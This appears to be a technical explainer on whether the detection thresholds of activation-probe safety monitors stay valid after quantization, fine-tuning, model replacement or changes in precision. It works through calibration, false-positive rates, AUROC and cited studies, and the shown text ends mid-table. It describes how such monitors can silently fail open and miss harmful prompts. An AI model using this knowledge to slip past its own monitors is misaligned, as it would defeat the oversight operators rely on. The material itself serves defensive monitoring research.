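# Do detection thresholds of latent-space safety monitors carry over to other models and quantized versions?

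## How a latent-space monitor works and how its threshold is set

A latent-space monitor is a safety detector that reads a language model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes between prompt and answer, instead of the text. Most are probes, which are small, usually linear classifiers that turn the activations for a prompt into a single score. When the score reaches a stored threshold T, the monitor flags the prompt, and the operator can block the answer or pass the exchange to a slower, better classifier. Developers usually choose T so that the monitor flags about 1% of harmless prompts.

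T is set on one model, but developers change their models often. They compress them to run on cheaper hardware (quantization), train them further on new data (fine-tuning) or replace them with the next release. If they keep the same probe and T, the monitor still produces scores without an error, but the share of harmless prompts it flags may no longer be 1%, and developers won't know unless they measure it.

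Probes are attractive because they need very little compute. A probe reuses activations that the guarded model has already computed, so the only extra work is the probe's own arithmetic. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, who trained probes to recognise high-stakes conversations at the research programme LASR Labs in 2025, estimate that a probe needs about a million times fewer operations than a comparable language-model monitor. Checking every conversation with a second language model can double the cost if that model is about as capable as the first, according to Kramár, Engels and colleagues in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). Even a smaller model adds overhead, which Cunningham, Peng and colleagues put at about 25% for screening Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.5 Haiku in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. Google runs probes on user-facing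 versions of Gemini, and a linear probe screens all traffic in the system that Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes.

Duan notes in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) that an activation monitor is harder to reuse on other models than a text filter, because it fits the internal geometry of a specific checkpoint (one saved set of weights).

### Activations, layers and the residual stream

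A transformer, the usual kind of language model, cuts its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward part, the MLP, which works on each token separately. Both parts add their output to the vector that came in. The running total is the residual stream, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, define as the original embedding plus the outputs of all previous layers:

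$$h^{(\ell)} = h^{(0)} + \sum_{i=1}^{\ell}\left(\text{attention}_i + \text{MLP}_i\right)$$

Most probes take as input $h^{(\ell)}$, a token's hidden state after layer $\ell$. This vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. With 4,096 entries per vector, a 300-token prompt produces about 1.2 million activations at every layer.

The architecture doesn't fix what a particular entry in the residual stream means. Elhage and colleagues observe that one could rotate the whole residual stream, rotate every matrix that interacts with it to match, and get a model that behaves exactly as before. A probe fitted to the original model would give meaningless results on the rotated copy. A probe that works on one model therefore may not work on another, even if both models write the same text.

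The sum above is also less predictable than it looks. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a short note on transformer mathematics, points out that every term depends non-linearly on the terms before it, so a small vector added at an early layer does not reach a later one unchanged. Even someone who knows exactly how a model's weights have changed must therefore run prompts through the changed model to measure the effect at the probe's layer.

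### From hidden state to score

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, give a complete recipe for a linear probe, and it is a fairly typical one:

1. Run the prompt $x$ through the model and keep every token's hidden state at one chosen layer.
2. Average these vectors over the tokens, which leaves one vector $h(x)$ for the whole prompt. This step is called pooling.
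3. Standardise each entry $k$ by subtracting its mean $\mu_k$ and dividing by its standard deviation $\sigma_k$, both taken over the probe's training prompts: $z_k = (h_k - \mu_k)/\sigma_k$.
4. Multiply each standardised entry by a weight and add an intercept $b$, which gives the score $s(x) = \sum_k w_k z_k + b$.
5. Flag the prompt if $s(x) \geq T$.

Standardisation puts all the entries on one scale. If an entry has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.3, a prompt that brings it to 1.4 gives it a standardised value of 2. With a weight of 0.5, the entry then adds 1 to the score.

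Logistic regression fits the weights and the intercept to best separate labelled harmful prompts from labelled harmless ones, with a penalty on large weights. Shire and Kim use 4,000 training prompts, half harmful and half harmless, and hold out a fifth. They try every second layer with several penalty strengths and keep the combination that best separates the held-out prompts on average over five random splits.

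Monitors differ most in how they pool information across tokens. Duan uses only the hidden state of the prompt's last token. Averaging works poorly on long inputs because the other tokens outweigh a harmful request that fills only a few. Kramár and colleagues tested this with harmful requests placed among whole code repositories. A linear probe with plain averaging missed 99.13% of them. A variant that computes a moving average along the prompt and keeps its highest value missed only 1.73%, but it flagged 13.55% of long harmless prompts, compared with 0.5% for plain averaging. On high-stakes conversations, McKenzie and colleagues found nearly the reverse. Plain averaging was among their three best methods, and taking the maximum or the last token did worse, probably because stakes depend on the context as a whole. No pooling rule is best in every case, and a threshold chosen under one rule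 has no particular meaning under another.

Many monitors also pass the score through a sigmoid function, which maps it to the range from 0 to 1. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses a sigmoid in its probe formula. The sigmoid preserves the order of the scores, so it changes the numerical value of T but not which prompts the monitor flags.

### Error rates, the operating point and AUROC

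Suppose a probe has scored ten prompts, five harmful and five harmless, and T is 2.0. The scores in the table are invented.

| Prompt | Label | Score | Flag at T = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write ransomware that spreads by email | harmful | 4.1 | yes |
| How do I build a pipe bomb? | harmful | 2.7 | yes |
| Explain how the 2017 Equifax breach happened | harmless | 2.2 | yes |
| Write a message that scares my ex into replying | harmful | 1.9 | no |
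| Help me get into my neighbour's email account | harmful | 1.2 | no |
| How do I kill a Python process? | harmless | 0.3 | no |
| Continue this story, in which a chemist recites his nerve gas recipe | harmful | −0.4 | no |
| Summarise this article on tax law | harmless | −0.9 | no |
| Translate this menu into French | harmless | −1.6 | no |
| Suggest a name for my cat | harmless | −2.5 | no |

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful prompts that the monitor flags, here 2 of 5, or 40%. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless prompts that it flags, here 1 of 5, or 20%. The two rates at T make up the monitor's operating point. Lowering T to 1.0 would raise the TPR to 80% without changing the FPR. Raising T to 2.5 would reduce the FPR to 0% and leave the TPR at 40%.

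AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well the scores rank harmful prompts above harmless ones. It is the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. The table contains 25 pairs of a harmful and a harmless prompt, and the harmful prompt scores higher in 21 of them. The Equifax question outscores three harmful prompts, and the Python question outscores one. The AUROC is therefore 21/25, or 0.84, and it does not depend on the threshold T.

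A probe with a high AUROC can still miss many positive cases at a low FPR. McKenzie and colleagues' best probes have a mean AUROC above 0.91, but at an FPR of 1% they catch only about 43% of the high-stakes cases. Llama-70B, prompted for the same task, catches about 55%. One of Shire and Kim's probes has an AUROC of 0.917 and a TPR of 39.6% at the same FPR. AUROC covers every FPR from 0 to 100%, while a deployed monitor operates only at FPRs near zero. For this reason, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues consider ordinary AUROC unreliable at low FPRs and use a logarithmic version that covers only FPRs between 0.1% and 10%.

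### Reading the threshold off harmless prompts

Almost all traffic is harmless, so even a low FPR means many false alarms. At a 1% FPR, a million harmless prompts produce 10,000 false alarms. Developers therefore tend to fix the FPR first and accept the resulting TPR.

The threshold T is set from a benign calibration set, a stored collection of harmless prompts that the probe has not trained on. The probe scores each prompt, and the scores are sorted from highest to lowest. With a 1% target false-positive rate, T is about the tenth-highest score for 1,000 prompts and about the fiftieth-highest for 5,000. Shire and Kim state the exact rule: T is the smallest score in the set that at most 1% of the prompts reach or exceed. If a tie at tenth place puts more than ten of the 1,000 prompts at or above that score, T moves up to the next distinct score. With fewer than 100 prompts, no score qualifies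 because even one prompt is more than 1% of the set, so T becomes infinite and the monitor never flags anything.

This procedure needs no examples of harmful prompts. About ten prompts at the top of the list determine T, so a different sample of 1,000 would give a somewhat different T. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) allows for this by choosing the rank so that an upper quantile of the false-alarm rate, and not just the observed share, stays within the false-alarm budget. This method assumes that calibration prompts and live prompts come from the same distribution, and a larger calibration set does not test that assumption.

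A monitor's false-positive rate is incomplete without the harmless prompts it was measured on, because the same 1% rate can require different thresholds on different prompts. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) sets each monitor's threshold to flag 1% of 10,000 opening messages from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, after removing toxic conversations, long messages and duplicates. The same thresholds flag between 2.0% and 3.6% of messages from LMSYS, another such collection. Thresholds set to flag 1% of LMSYS are higher and flag only 0.2% to 0.5% of WildChat. With the same model and linear probe, 270 of 344 test requests get past the probe at the WildChat threshold and 326 at the LMSYS threshold.

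Kramár and colleagues choose the threshold that minimises a weighted sum of errors on validation data, rather than fixing the FPR directly. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack, but a false alarm on a harmless cybersecurity question, which is easy to mistake for an attack, counts less than a miss. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues set the threshold for their text-reading classifiers so that they flag 0.1% of WildChat. Both methods give a threshold on one particular model's score scale.

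### What a stored threshold depends on

T usually sits in a configuration file as a bare number. Besides the probe's own weights and intercept, its meaning depends on:

- the weights of the model, which produce the hidden states;
- the precision in which the serving software stores and computes the model's numbers;
- the layer from which the probe takes its input;
- the pooling rule, including which tokens count (Shire and Kim average over the whole raw prompt in one phase of their experiments and over the user's message alone in the other);
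- the means and standard deviations that standardise the hidden state;
- the chat template, the fixed text and markers that software wraps around a user's message before the model receives it;
- the harmless prompts in the calibration set.

The chat template is easy to overlook because it can change together with the weights. For example, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds a default system block that Llama-3-8B-Instruct lacks, so the two models receive different input for the same user message.

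Since the score is a weighted sum, the effect of any change in the hidden state is easy to write down. If the pooled vector moves by $\delta$, the score moves by

$$\Delta s = \sum_k \frac{w_k\,\delta_k}{\sigma_k}$$

A shift in an entry changes the score more when the probe's weight on that entry is large and the entry's usual spread $\sigma_k$ is small. Two changes of the same overall size can therefore have quite different effects on the score, and shifts in different entries can cancel each other.

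Shire and Kim ran the same Mistral-7B weights on two types of graphics processor, the V100 and the A100. The activations agreed bit for bit at only 1 of 17 layers. Yet at all 17, the FPR at the stored threshold stayed between 0.9995 and 1.0029 times its original value, a change too small for an operator to notice.

### Number formats and quantization methods

Lowering precision is one of the most common changes developers make to a finished model. The table lists five common formats, and its last column gives the approximate memory for the weights of a model with 7 billion parameters.

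| Format | Bits | How it represents a number | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| fp32 | 32 | floating point, about seven significant digits | 28 GB |
| bf16 | 16 | floating point, the range of fp32 but only two to three digits | 14 GB |
| fp16 | 16 | floating point, about three digits, nothing above 65,504 | 14 GB |
| INT8 | 8 | one of 256 whole numbers, times a shared scale | 7 GB |
| INT4 | 4 | one of 16 whole numbers, times a shared scale | 3.5 GB |

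Developers commonly release models in bf16, and Duan uses it as the starting point for every comparison. Quantization then reduces each weight from 16 bits to 8 or 4. For a block of weights whose largest value is 0.7, an INT4 scheme with whole numbers from −7 to 7 would use a scale of 0.1. A weight of 0.23 would be stored as 2 and decoded as 0.2. If the block also contained a weight of 7.0, the scale would have to be 1.0, and the 0.23 would be decoded as zero. A few extreme values can therefore make the other weights in a block less precise, and the main quantization methods differ largely in how they limit this loss.

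bitsandbytes is a software library that converts weights while the model loads and needs no sample data. Its INT8 mode keeps the few dimensions with extreme activations in 16 bits. Its 4-bit format, NF4, places the 16 levels to suit weights that follow a bell curve, where INT4 spaces them evenly.

GPTQ rounds each layer's weights in stages. After rounding some, it adjusts the weights it hasn't yet rounded to cancel part of the resulting error on a sample of text.

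AWQ uses sample activations to find the weights that most affect the output, and scales them up beforehand so that rounding changes them less.

SmoothQuant prepares a model for 8-bit weights and 8-bit activations (W8A8). It scales down the activation channels that have extreme values and scales up the matching weights by the same factor, which leaves their product unchanged and makes both easier to round.

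The sample text for GPTQ and AWQ is also called calibration data, but it is unrelated to a monitor's benign calibration set. Duan classes GPTQ and AWQ as weight-only methods and SmoothQuant as activation-aware, although the A in AWQ also stands for "activation-aware". Under a weight-only method, the model still computes its activations in 16 bits, but they differ from the original model's because the weights have changed. Under W8A8, the serving software also rounds the activations that enter each matrix multiplication, which adds a second source of error to the hidden state at the probe's layer.

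## Why a threshold can fail while the monitor still ranks prompts correctly

Suppose a model update raises the score of every prompt, harmful or harmless, by the same amount $c$. AUROC depends only on which of two scores is higher, and adding $c$ to both makes no difference to that:

$$s(\text{harmful}) + c > s(\text{harmless}) + c \iff s(\text{harmful}) > s(\text{harmless})$$

The FPR does change if the operator freezes the threshold at its pre-update value, $T$. The monitor now flags a harmless prompt when $s + c \geq T$, or equivalently $s \geq T - c$. This has the same effect as lowering the threshold by $c$ on the old model. The monitor flags more harmless prompts and more harmful ones, while AUROC stays the same.

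By the formula for $\Delta s$ above, an update shifts all scores equally whenever it moves every prompt's pooled vector by the same $\delta$. *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (Varshney, 2026) gives quantization as a possible cause, since some methods add a fixed offset to each channel of the activations. Real updates don't shift every score by exactly the same amount, but they can come close enough to make the threshold fail. In the largest change that Shire and Kim measured, the FPR rose from 1.0% to 15.1% while AUROC fell by only 0.006.

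The FPR also changes when the prompts change, as with WildChat and LMSYS above, and again the ranking can stay intact. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) fits an activation probe for compliance in each of 20 subject domains and applies it to the other 19. AUROC is 0.943 across domains, compared with 0.952 within them. A threshold that gives a 5% FPR in its own domain gives a tolerable median of 7% in the others, but 26% to 31% at the 95th percentile. Medical classifiers that recognise tumours from gene activity have the same problem. According to *REDE* (2026), a new group of patients or a new measuring platform can move the scores of both classes across a fixed threshold without changing their ranking.

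It therefore makes sense to report how any change affects both the ranking and the detection rate at the chosen threshold. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) does this for detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. It uses AUROC for the ranking and the TPR at the chosen threshold for the share of attacks the detector catches.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical monitor, harmless scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and harmful scores with mean 3 and the same standard deviation. A threshold of T = 2.326 has 1% of harmless scores above it, so the FPR is 1%. The threshold is 0.674 below the harmful mean, so 75% of harmful scores are above it and the TPR is 75%.

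AUROC follows from the distance between the two means. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, gives the standard derivation. Let $d'$ be this distance in standard deviations. If we draw one harmful and one harmless score at random, their difference follows a bell curve with mean $d'$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$. The probability that the difference is positive is

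$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. With $d' = 3$ this gives 0.983.

The table shows how several changes affect this monitor. The last column gives the TPR after the operator resets T to return the FPR to 1%.

| Change to the scores | FPR at old T | TPR at old T | AUROC | TPR at new T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
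| None | 1.0% | 75% | 0.983 | 75% |
| Both classes move up by 0.5 | 3.4% | 88% | 0.983 | 75% |
| Both classes move down by 0.5 | 0.24% | 57% | 0.983 | 75% |
| Harmless scores spread out by 20% | 2.6% | 75% | 0.973 | 58% |
| Harmful mean falls from 3 to 2 | 1.0% | 37% | 0.921 | 37% |
| Signal direction turns by 30° | 1.0% | 61% | 0.967 | 61% |

An upward shift in scores of half a standard deviation more than triples the false alarms. Operators will probably notice this, because users complain about blocked requests or the second-stage classifier receives more prompts. A downward shift of the same size is harder to spot and more dangerous. False alarms drop to a quarter, which looks like an improvement, while the share of harmful prompts missed rises from 25% to 43%.

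Shire and Kim say a frozen threshold "fails closed" when it flags at least twice as many harmless prompts as before, and "fails open" when it flags at most half as many. In this example, shifting the harmless scores up by 0.27 standard deviations makes the threshold fail closed, and shifting them down by 0.25 makes it fail open. With no shift, a 13% increase in their spread also doubles the FPR. These changes are so small that plots of all the scores before and after would overlap almost completely. The FPR changes this much because it depends only on the few harmless prompts with the highest scores.

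### The same shift does more at a lower target rate

The stricter a monitor's FPR target, the more a given shift in scores multiplies its FPR. In the example, a 5% target puts the threshold at 1.645, and a shift of +0.5 raises the FPR to 12.6%, or 2.5 times the target. The same shift multiplies the FPR by 3.4 at a 1% target and by 4.8 at 0.1%. The bell curve falls proportionally faster further out, so a higher threshold has more prompts just below it relative to the number above it, and a small shift pushes many of them over.

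Although the false alarm rate grows by a larger factor at the 1% target, the shift adds more false alarms at the 5% target, about 76,000 per million harmless prompts compared with about 24,000 at the 1% target. An operator mainly worried about human reviewers' workload may care more about the absolute number.

Shire and Kim found the same pattern in real models. They measured 18 combinations of an update and a dataset at the 1% and 5% targets. In five of them, the FPR at the 1% target rose to between 2.1 and 3.2 times its old value, so the threshold failed closed. At the 5% target, the FPR in the same five rose to between 1.6 and 1.8 times its old value, which is below their cut-off of two.

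A looser target for the false positive rate (FPR) is not necessarily safer. Shire and Kim also tested whether the FPR missed its target by more after an update than it does when the unchanged model is calibrated on different samples. They could show this for two of seven updates at a 1% target and six of seven at 5%. Sampling noise is less than half as large at 5%, which makes a real change easier to detect, but they report that this does not explain the difference and that they do not know what does. A result at one target rate may therefore not hold at another.

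### Four ways in which the scores can change

A translation is the uniform shift described above. It only moves the monitor along its old trade-off between FPR and TPR, so re-setting T corrects it completely. If every score rises by 0.5, raising T by 0.5 restores the old decision on every prompt. The operator can re-set T from the new scores of the harmless prompts, without knowing the size of the shift.

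A change of spread moves scores further from their mean or closer to it. If the update multiplies every score by 1.2, the order stays the same and AUROC remains at 0.983, but the FPR at the old T rises to 2.6%. A new T again restores the old decisions. If only the harmless scores spread out, as in the table, more of them overlap with the harmful scores. At the old T, the TPR stays at 75% but the FPR rises. Raising T to 2.79 returns the FPR to 1% but lowers the TPR to 58%.

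Attenuation means that the difference between harmful and harmless prompts shrinks relative to the ordinary variation in the scores. In the table, the harmful mean falls from 3 to 2 while the harmless scores stay the same. The TPR falls from 75% to 37%, but an operator who checks only harmless prompts will not notice, because the FPR remains at exactly 1%. Re-setting T on the harmless prompts gives the same value as before. Lowering T by hand would catch more harmful prompts but also cause more false alarms. AUROC falls from 0.983 to 0.921, so it reveals the problem that the FPR misses. It is useful to check both, because of these two measures, this kind of attenuation changes only AUROC and a translation changes only the FPR at T.

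Rotation occurs in activation space, before the probe computes a score. Tsatsos defines a model's safety direction as the direction from its average activation on safe prompts to its average activation on unsafe ones. An update can turn this direction while the probe's weights stay unchanged. Because the score depends only on the component of the hidden state along the weights, the probe may lose part of the signal. If both classes form round clouds of equal size and the direction turns by an angle $\theta$ away from the weights, the probe keeps a fraction $\cos\theta$ of the separation, or 87% at 30°. In the example, this rotation reduces the distance between the means from 3 to 2.6, AUROC to 0.967 and the TPR to 61%.

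Such a rotation attenuates the scores, and a new T cannot restore the lost separation. To recover it, the operator has to train a new probe or map the new activations back into the old coordinates. If the average hidden state of harmless prompts also moves along the probe's weights, the scores undergo a translation as well. A new T corrects the translation but not the lost separation.

A large rotation of the safety direction can leave a probe's ranking of prompts almost unchanged. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, one tuned to follow instructions and one distilled (trained on reasoning text written by a stronger model). The safety direction had turned by 17° to 35°, yet AUROC on the main test set changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. In the distilled models, the old probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation that newly trained probes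 achieved, more than the 82% to 86% that the cosine rule predicts.

Tsatsos's explanation is that part of the rotation was perpendicular to the probe's weights. A high-dimensional vector can turn in thousands of directions, and most of them do not change the weighted sum that the probe computes. This fits the data, but the comparison rests on four model families, and Tsatsos presents it as exploratory. In the instruction-tuned models, the old probe kept more than the rule predicts in some families and less in others. The angle between two safety directions is a poor substitute for testing the probe, so the rotation Varshney detected in a model quantized to INT4 does not by itself show whether a monitor still works on such a model.

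### How much a new threshold recovers

Varshney compared translation and attenuation on 1,200 artificial examples, each with 64 dimensions, for which the right answer is known. For translation, Varshney added an offset along the direction that carries the signal. For attenuation, Varshney multiplied the component along that direction by 0.6 or 0.3 and left the others unchanged, which weakened the signal relative to the noise. The table gives the original probe's accuracy with its old threshold and with a new one.

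| Change | AUROC | Accuracy, old T | Accuracy, new T | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.804 | 0.735 | 0.719 | – |
| Large translation | 0.804 | 0.550 | 0.719 | 91% |
| Attenuation to 0.6 | 0.759 | 0.675 | 0.685 | 17% |
| Attenuation to 0.3 | 0.670 | 0.579 | 0.635 | 37% |
| Translation and attenuation to 0.6 | 0.759 | 0.648 | 0.685 | 43% |

After the large translation, the probe was right only 55% of the time, not much better than chance, although its AUROC had not changed. Choosing a new threshold recovered 91% of the lost accuracy. The remaining 9% was lost because of the new threshold, not the translation. Even on unchanged data, the new threshold was 1.7 percentage points less accurate than the old one, probably because Varshney had to estimate it from a limited sample. For the same reason, choosing a new threshold can lower accuracy when the old one is still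 nearly right. After a very small translation, accuracy fell from 0.723 to 0.719 when the threshold was reset.

After attenuation, a new threshold recovered only 17% of the lost accuracy when the attenuation was milder and 37% when it was more severe. The 37% is a share of a much larger loss, and accuracy still ended up lower in the more severe case (0.635 compared with 0.685).

Varshney calculated these shares against a probe retrained on the changed data. The retrained probe matched the original accuracy in three of the four cases and came close in the fourth. Retraining worked because the signal was weaker but still present in the activations, and a retrained probe can give the weakened component more weight. The test therefore shows that a new threshold is the wrong repair for attenuation. It doesn't show that retraining always succeeds, because retraining would fail if an update had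 erased the signal.

These percentages would be different for a monitor that has to keep its FPR at 1%, as safety monitors usually do, because Varshney set the thresholds for high accuracy on harmful and harmless examples together. In the Gaussian example, re-setting T for a 1% FPR recovers none of the loss from attenuation. Varshney also constructed the changes by hand, so the test does not measure how often translation or attenuation occurs when developers update real models.

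AUROC alone cannot show whether the scores have been translated, because it can stay the same after a large translation and can fall with or without one. Varshney recommends plotting each prompt's new score against its old score and fitting a straight line. After a pure translation, the line has a slope of 1 and is only shifted up or down. After the attenuation to 0.6, the slope was 0.69 and the points scattered around the line ($R^2$ = 0.95). After the attenuation to 0.3, the slope was 0.45 and $R^2$ was 0.72.

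The slopes are higher than 0.6 and 0.3 because the score also contains components that Varshney did not weaken. The slope can therefore show that attenuation occurred, but it understates how much. The scatter around the line also matters. If an update only multiplied all scores by 0.7, the slope would be 0.7, but every point would lie exactly on the line and the ranking would be intact, so a new threshold would be enough.

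### Mean and spread in real updates

Shire and Kim asked which of these changes explain what happens to the FPR in real models. Their two-moment model uses only the mean and the standard deviation of the harmless scores. Let these be $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ before the update and $\mu_1$ and $\sigma_1$ after it. The model takes each harmless prompt's old score $s_{\text{old}}(x)$ and converts it to

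$$\tilde{s}(x) = \mu_1 + \left(s_{\text{old}}(x) - \mu_0\right)\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_0}$$

The converted scores have the new mean and spread but keep the shape of the old distribution. Shire and Kim then count how many reach the frozen T and divide the resulting FPR by the old one. If this ratio is close to the one they measure, a change in mean and spread is enough to explain the change in the FPR.

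For example, suppose harmless scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 before an update, and a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 1.1 after it. A prompt that scored 2.0 before the update gets a converted score of 0.2 + 2.0 × 1.1 = 2.4. With the threshold T at 2.326, the monitor did not flag this prompt before the update, but the two-moment model predicts that it will flag the prompt afterwards.

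Shire and Kim tested the model on nine updates at seven layers each, 63 cases in total. They recorded their predictions before they had any evaluation scores for these updates. The modelled ratio was within a factor of 1.5 of the measured one in 90.5% of cases. For a simpler version that allows only for a translation, and so leaves the spread unchanged, the figure was 73.0%.

These percentages make the predictions look better than they are, because the FPR changed by more than a factor of 1.5 in only 22 of the 63 cases. A prediction of no change would have been within that factor in the other 41 (65%). The 22 cases are a better test, and in them the two-moment model was close enough in 17 (77.3%) and translation alone in 9 (40.9%). Shire and Kim selected these cases after seeing the results, and the sample is small, but the gap between the two versions is wide.

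An earlier and larger set of 156 cases supports the same conclusion. The FPR moved in 120 of them, and the two-moment model predicted the new FPR to within a factor of 1.5 in 86% of these, while translation alone did so in 27%. This evidence is weaker in one respect, because Shire and Kim had not registered the predictions beforehand.

Both results suggest that real updates change the spread of harmless scores as well as their mean, so an operator who corrects only for the change in the mean will often still miss the target. *Rankings Survive, Scales Drift*, an anonymous 2026 submission cited by Shire and Kim, studied probes that predict the errors of vision-language models and found that further training mostly shifts the scores by a constant amount. How much the spread matters may therefore depend on what the probe detects and on the kind of model.

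There is less evidence that the updates destroyed the signal. When Shire and Kim trained a new probe on the changed model, its AUROC differed from the old one's by a median of only 0.002, so harmful and harmless prompts were about as easy to separate as before. But resetting the threshold did not always restore the old TPR. After the Mistral-7B update with the largest rise in FPR, a new threshold returned the FPR to 1%, but the monitor then caught 35.1% of harmful prompts, down from 39.6% before the update.

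The two-moment model explains a change in the FPR but does not forecast it, because $\mu_1$ and $\sigma_1$ are calculated from the same harmless prompts whose FPR is in question. Getting these values requires running the prompts through the updated model, after which one can measure the FPR directly by counting how many prompts reach T.

The modelled FPR is also less accurate for some changes than for others. In one experiment, Shire and Kim moved all scores on the updated models up or down by fixed amounts. The modelled FPR was within a factor of 1.5 of the measured one in only 65.6% of cases, and every miss followed a downward shift. After such a shift, only the highest harmless scores still reach T, so the FPR depends on the exact shape of the distribution's upper tail, which the mean and standard deviation do not describe. The counts also become very small. With 2,000 test prompts, an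 FPR of 0.24% means about five flags. Shire and Kim suspected that unusually heavy upper tails caused the misses, but their own test did not support this.

Harmful scores do not appear in the formula at all, so it reveals nothing about an attenuation that leaves the harmless scores in place.

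## Serving the same model at lower precision

Developers quantize a model to get the same answers from cheaper hardware. There is good evidence that probes still rank prompts correctly at 8 bits and, with careful methods, at 4, but hardly any evidence on whether a monitor's threshold carries over. No published study appears to report the FPR at a frozen threshold on a model quantized to INT8 or INT4.

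### What quantization does to the ranking

Duan trained linear probes on two models in bf16, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and applied them unchanged to quantized copies of those models. The four tasks are detecting harmful requests, detecting high-stakes situations, detecting personal data, and telling unsafe requests from safe ones that only sound unsafe. For each model and task, Duan trained five probes at each of six layers, each on a different 85% of the training prompts. Each combination of model, task, quantization method, layer and probe counts as one cell.

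| Method | Models | Cells | Median change in AUROC | Big drops | Operational failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bitsandbytes INT8 and NF4 | both | 480 | −0.0021 | 1.46% | 0 |
| GPTQ and AWQ | Qwen only | 240 | −0.0059 | 3.33% | 0 |
| SmoothQuant (W8A8) | Qwen only | 120 | −0.0062 | 0.83% | 0 |

A big drop is a fall in AUROC of at least 0.05, and an operational failure is an AUROC below 0.70 on the changed model. The 840 quantized cells had 16 big drops, none of them in the high-stakes task. When Duan fine-tuned the models instead, 43% to 54% of the cells had a big drop. The contrast holds for any cut-off from 0.03 to 0.07, with fewer than 7% of the quantized cells counting as big drops. AUROC stayed nearly flat at all six layers, so depth made little difference either.

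The number 840 overstates the breadth of the evidence, because the five probes in each setting share a model, a layer and a test set. There are 168 distinct settings, on only two models. The table also can't show that bitsandbytes causes smaller drops than the other methods, because only the bitsandbytes median includes Gemma. Still, 16 large drops and no operational failures are reassuring for anyone who needs only the ranking.

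### What this leaves open about the threshold

Duan also recorded the TPR at FPRs of 1% and 5%, but these figures describe a monitor whose threshold T has been re-set to give that FPR on the changed model. Duan also pools the figures across all twelve kinds of update, and two thirds of the cells come from fine-tuning. The median TPR at a 1% FPR fell by 3 to 12 percentage points depending on the task, but we can't tell how much of this drop, if any, quantization caused.

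In any case, the test sets would have been too small to evaluate a frozen threshold. Each task has at most 1,000 examples, with 30% used for testing and half of those harmless, which leaves at most about 150 harmless test prompts. With 150 prompts, one more flagged prompt raises the measured FPR by 0.67 percentage points, so the test set can't reliably distinguish an FPR of 1% from one of 2%.

The small changes in AUROC don't rule out a large change in the FPR. In the update where Shire and Kim saw the FPR rise from 1.0% to 15.1%, AUROC changed by at most 0.0058, which is less than the median fall under SmoothQuant in the table above. Quantization may not have the same effect on the FPR. Shire and Kim point out that Duan gives no FPR at a frozen threshold, and Shire and Kim's own main results come from fine-tuned and newly released models. They also cite a study in which Bakker and Louizos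 froze probes across quantized versions of Qwen2.5, but describe its results in terms of AUROC.

There are reasons to expect a small change and reasons to expect a larger one. Varshney writes the activation of the quantized model as

$$h_q(x) = h(x) + D(x)$$

where $h(x)$ is the original activation for prompt $x$ and $D(x)$ is the error that quantization adds. Methods such as GPTQ keep $D(x)$ small by design. But the rounding errors in the weights are the same for every prompt, and all prompts have part of their activations in common, so part of $D(x)$ is the same for every prompt too. This part adds a constant to every score. The rest varies between prompts and acts more like noise.

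In the previous section's worked example, a constant of about a quarter of a standard deviation was enough to double or halve the FPR. The constant for a real safety probe at INT8 or INT4 is easy to measure, since it takes one pass of the benign calibration set through the quantized model, but nobody seems to have published it.

The closest result on thresholds comes from pruning, which removes weights instead of rounding them. Shire and Kim cite a 2026 submission in which a frozen probe for harmful prompts flagged a smaller share of prompts at a fixed threshold after 2:4 pruning, which sets two of every four neighbouring weights to zero.

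We can't assume that quantization also lowers the flag rate. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (Duan, 2026) compares pruning with simple rounding to 6 bits. It measures damage to features, which are components of the activations identified by a separately trained network called a sparse autoencoder. Duan chose the amount of pruning so that both methods left the model about equally good at predicting text. In the small model Pythia-70M, 39% of the features failed the study's survival criterion after pruning and 38% after rounding. In Gemma-2-2B, the shares were 61% and 49%. The two methods damaged mostly the same features. Two compressed models can therefore predict text equally well and still differ in the activations that a probe depends on.

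### Batch size and floating-point format

Precision can also change without quantizing the weights, for example when an operator calibrates the monitor in fp32 but serves the model in bf16. Batch size can have a similar effect. Serving software groups requests into batches whose size changes with traffic, and graphics processors may split long sums differently for different batch sizes. Because computers round after each addition, the order of the additions can change the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 + 4 comes to 1,000 if one adds from left to right, but to 1,010 if one adds the two fours first. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different activations.

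Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured how much this affects probes, using Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B with batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16, in fp32, bf16 and fp16. Khatri trained 768 probes to classify film reviews as positive or negative and to recognise spam, always at a batch size of 4. Khatri then ran a subset of the probes twice on the same examples, changing the batch size, format or both between runs, and counted how many individual classifications changed.

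| Token whose activation the probe reads | Verdicts changed, all examples | Same generated text | Different generated text | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
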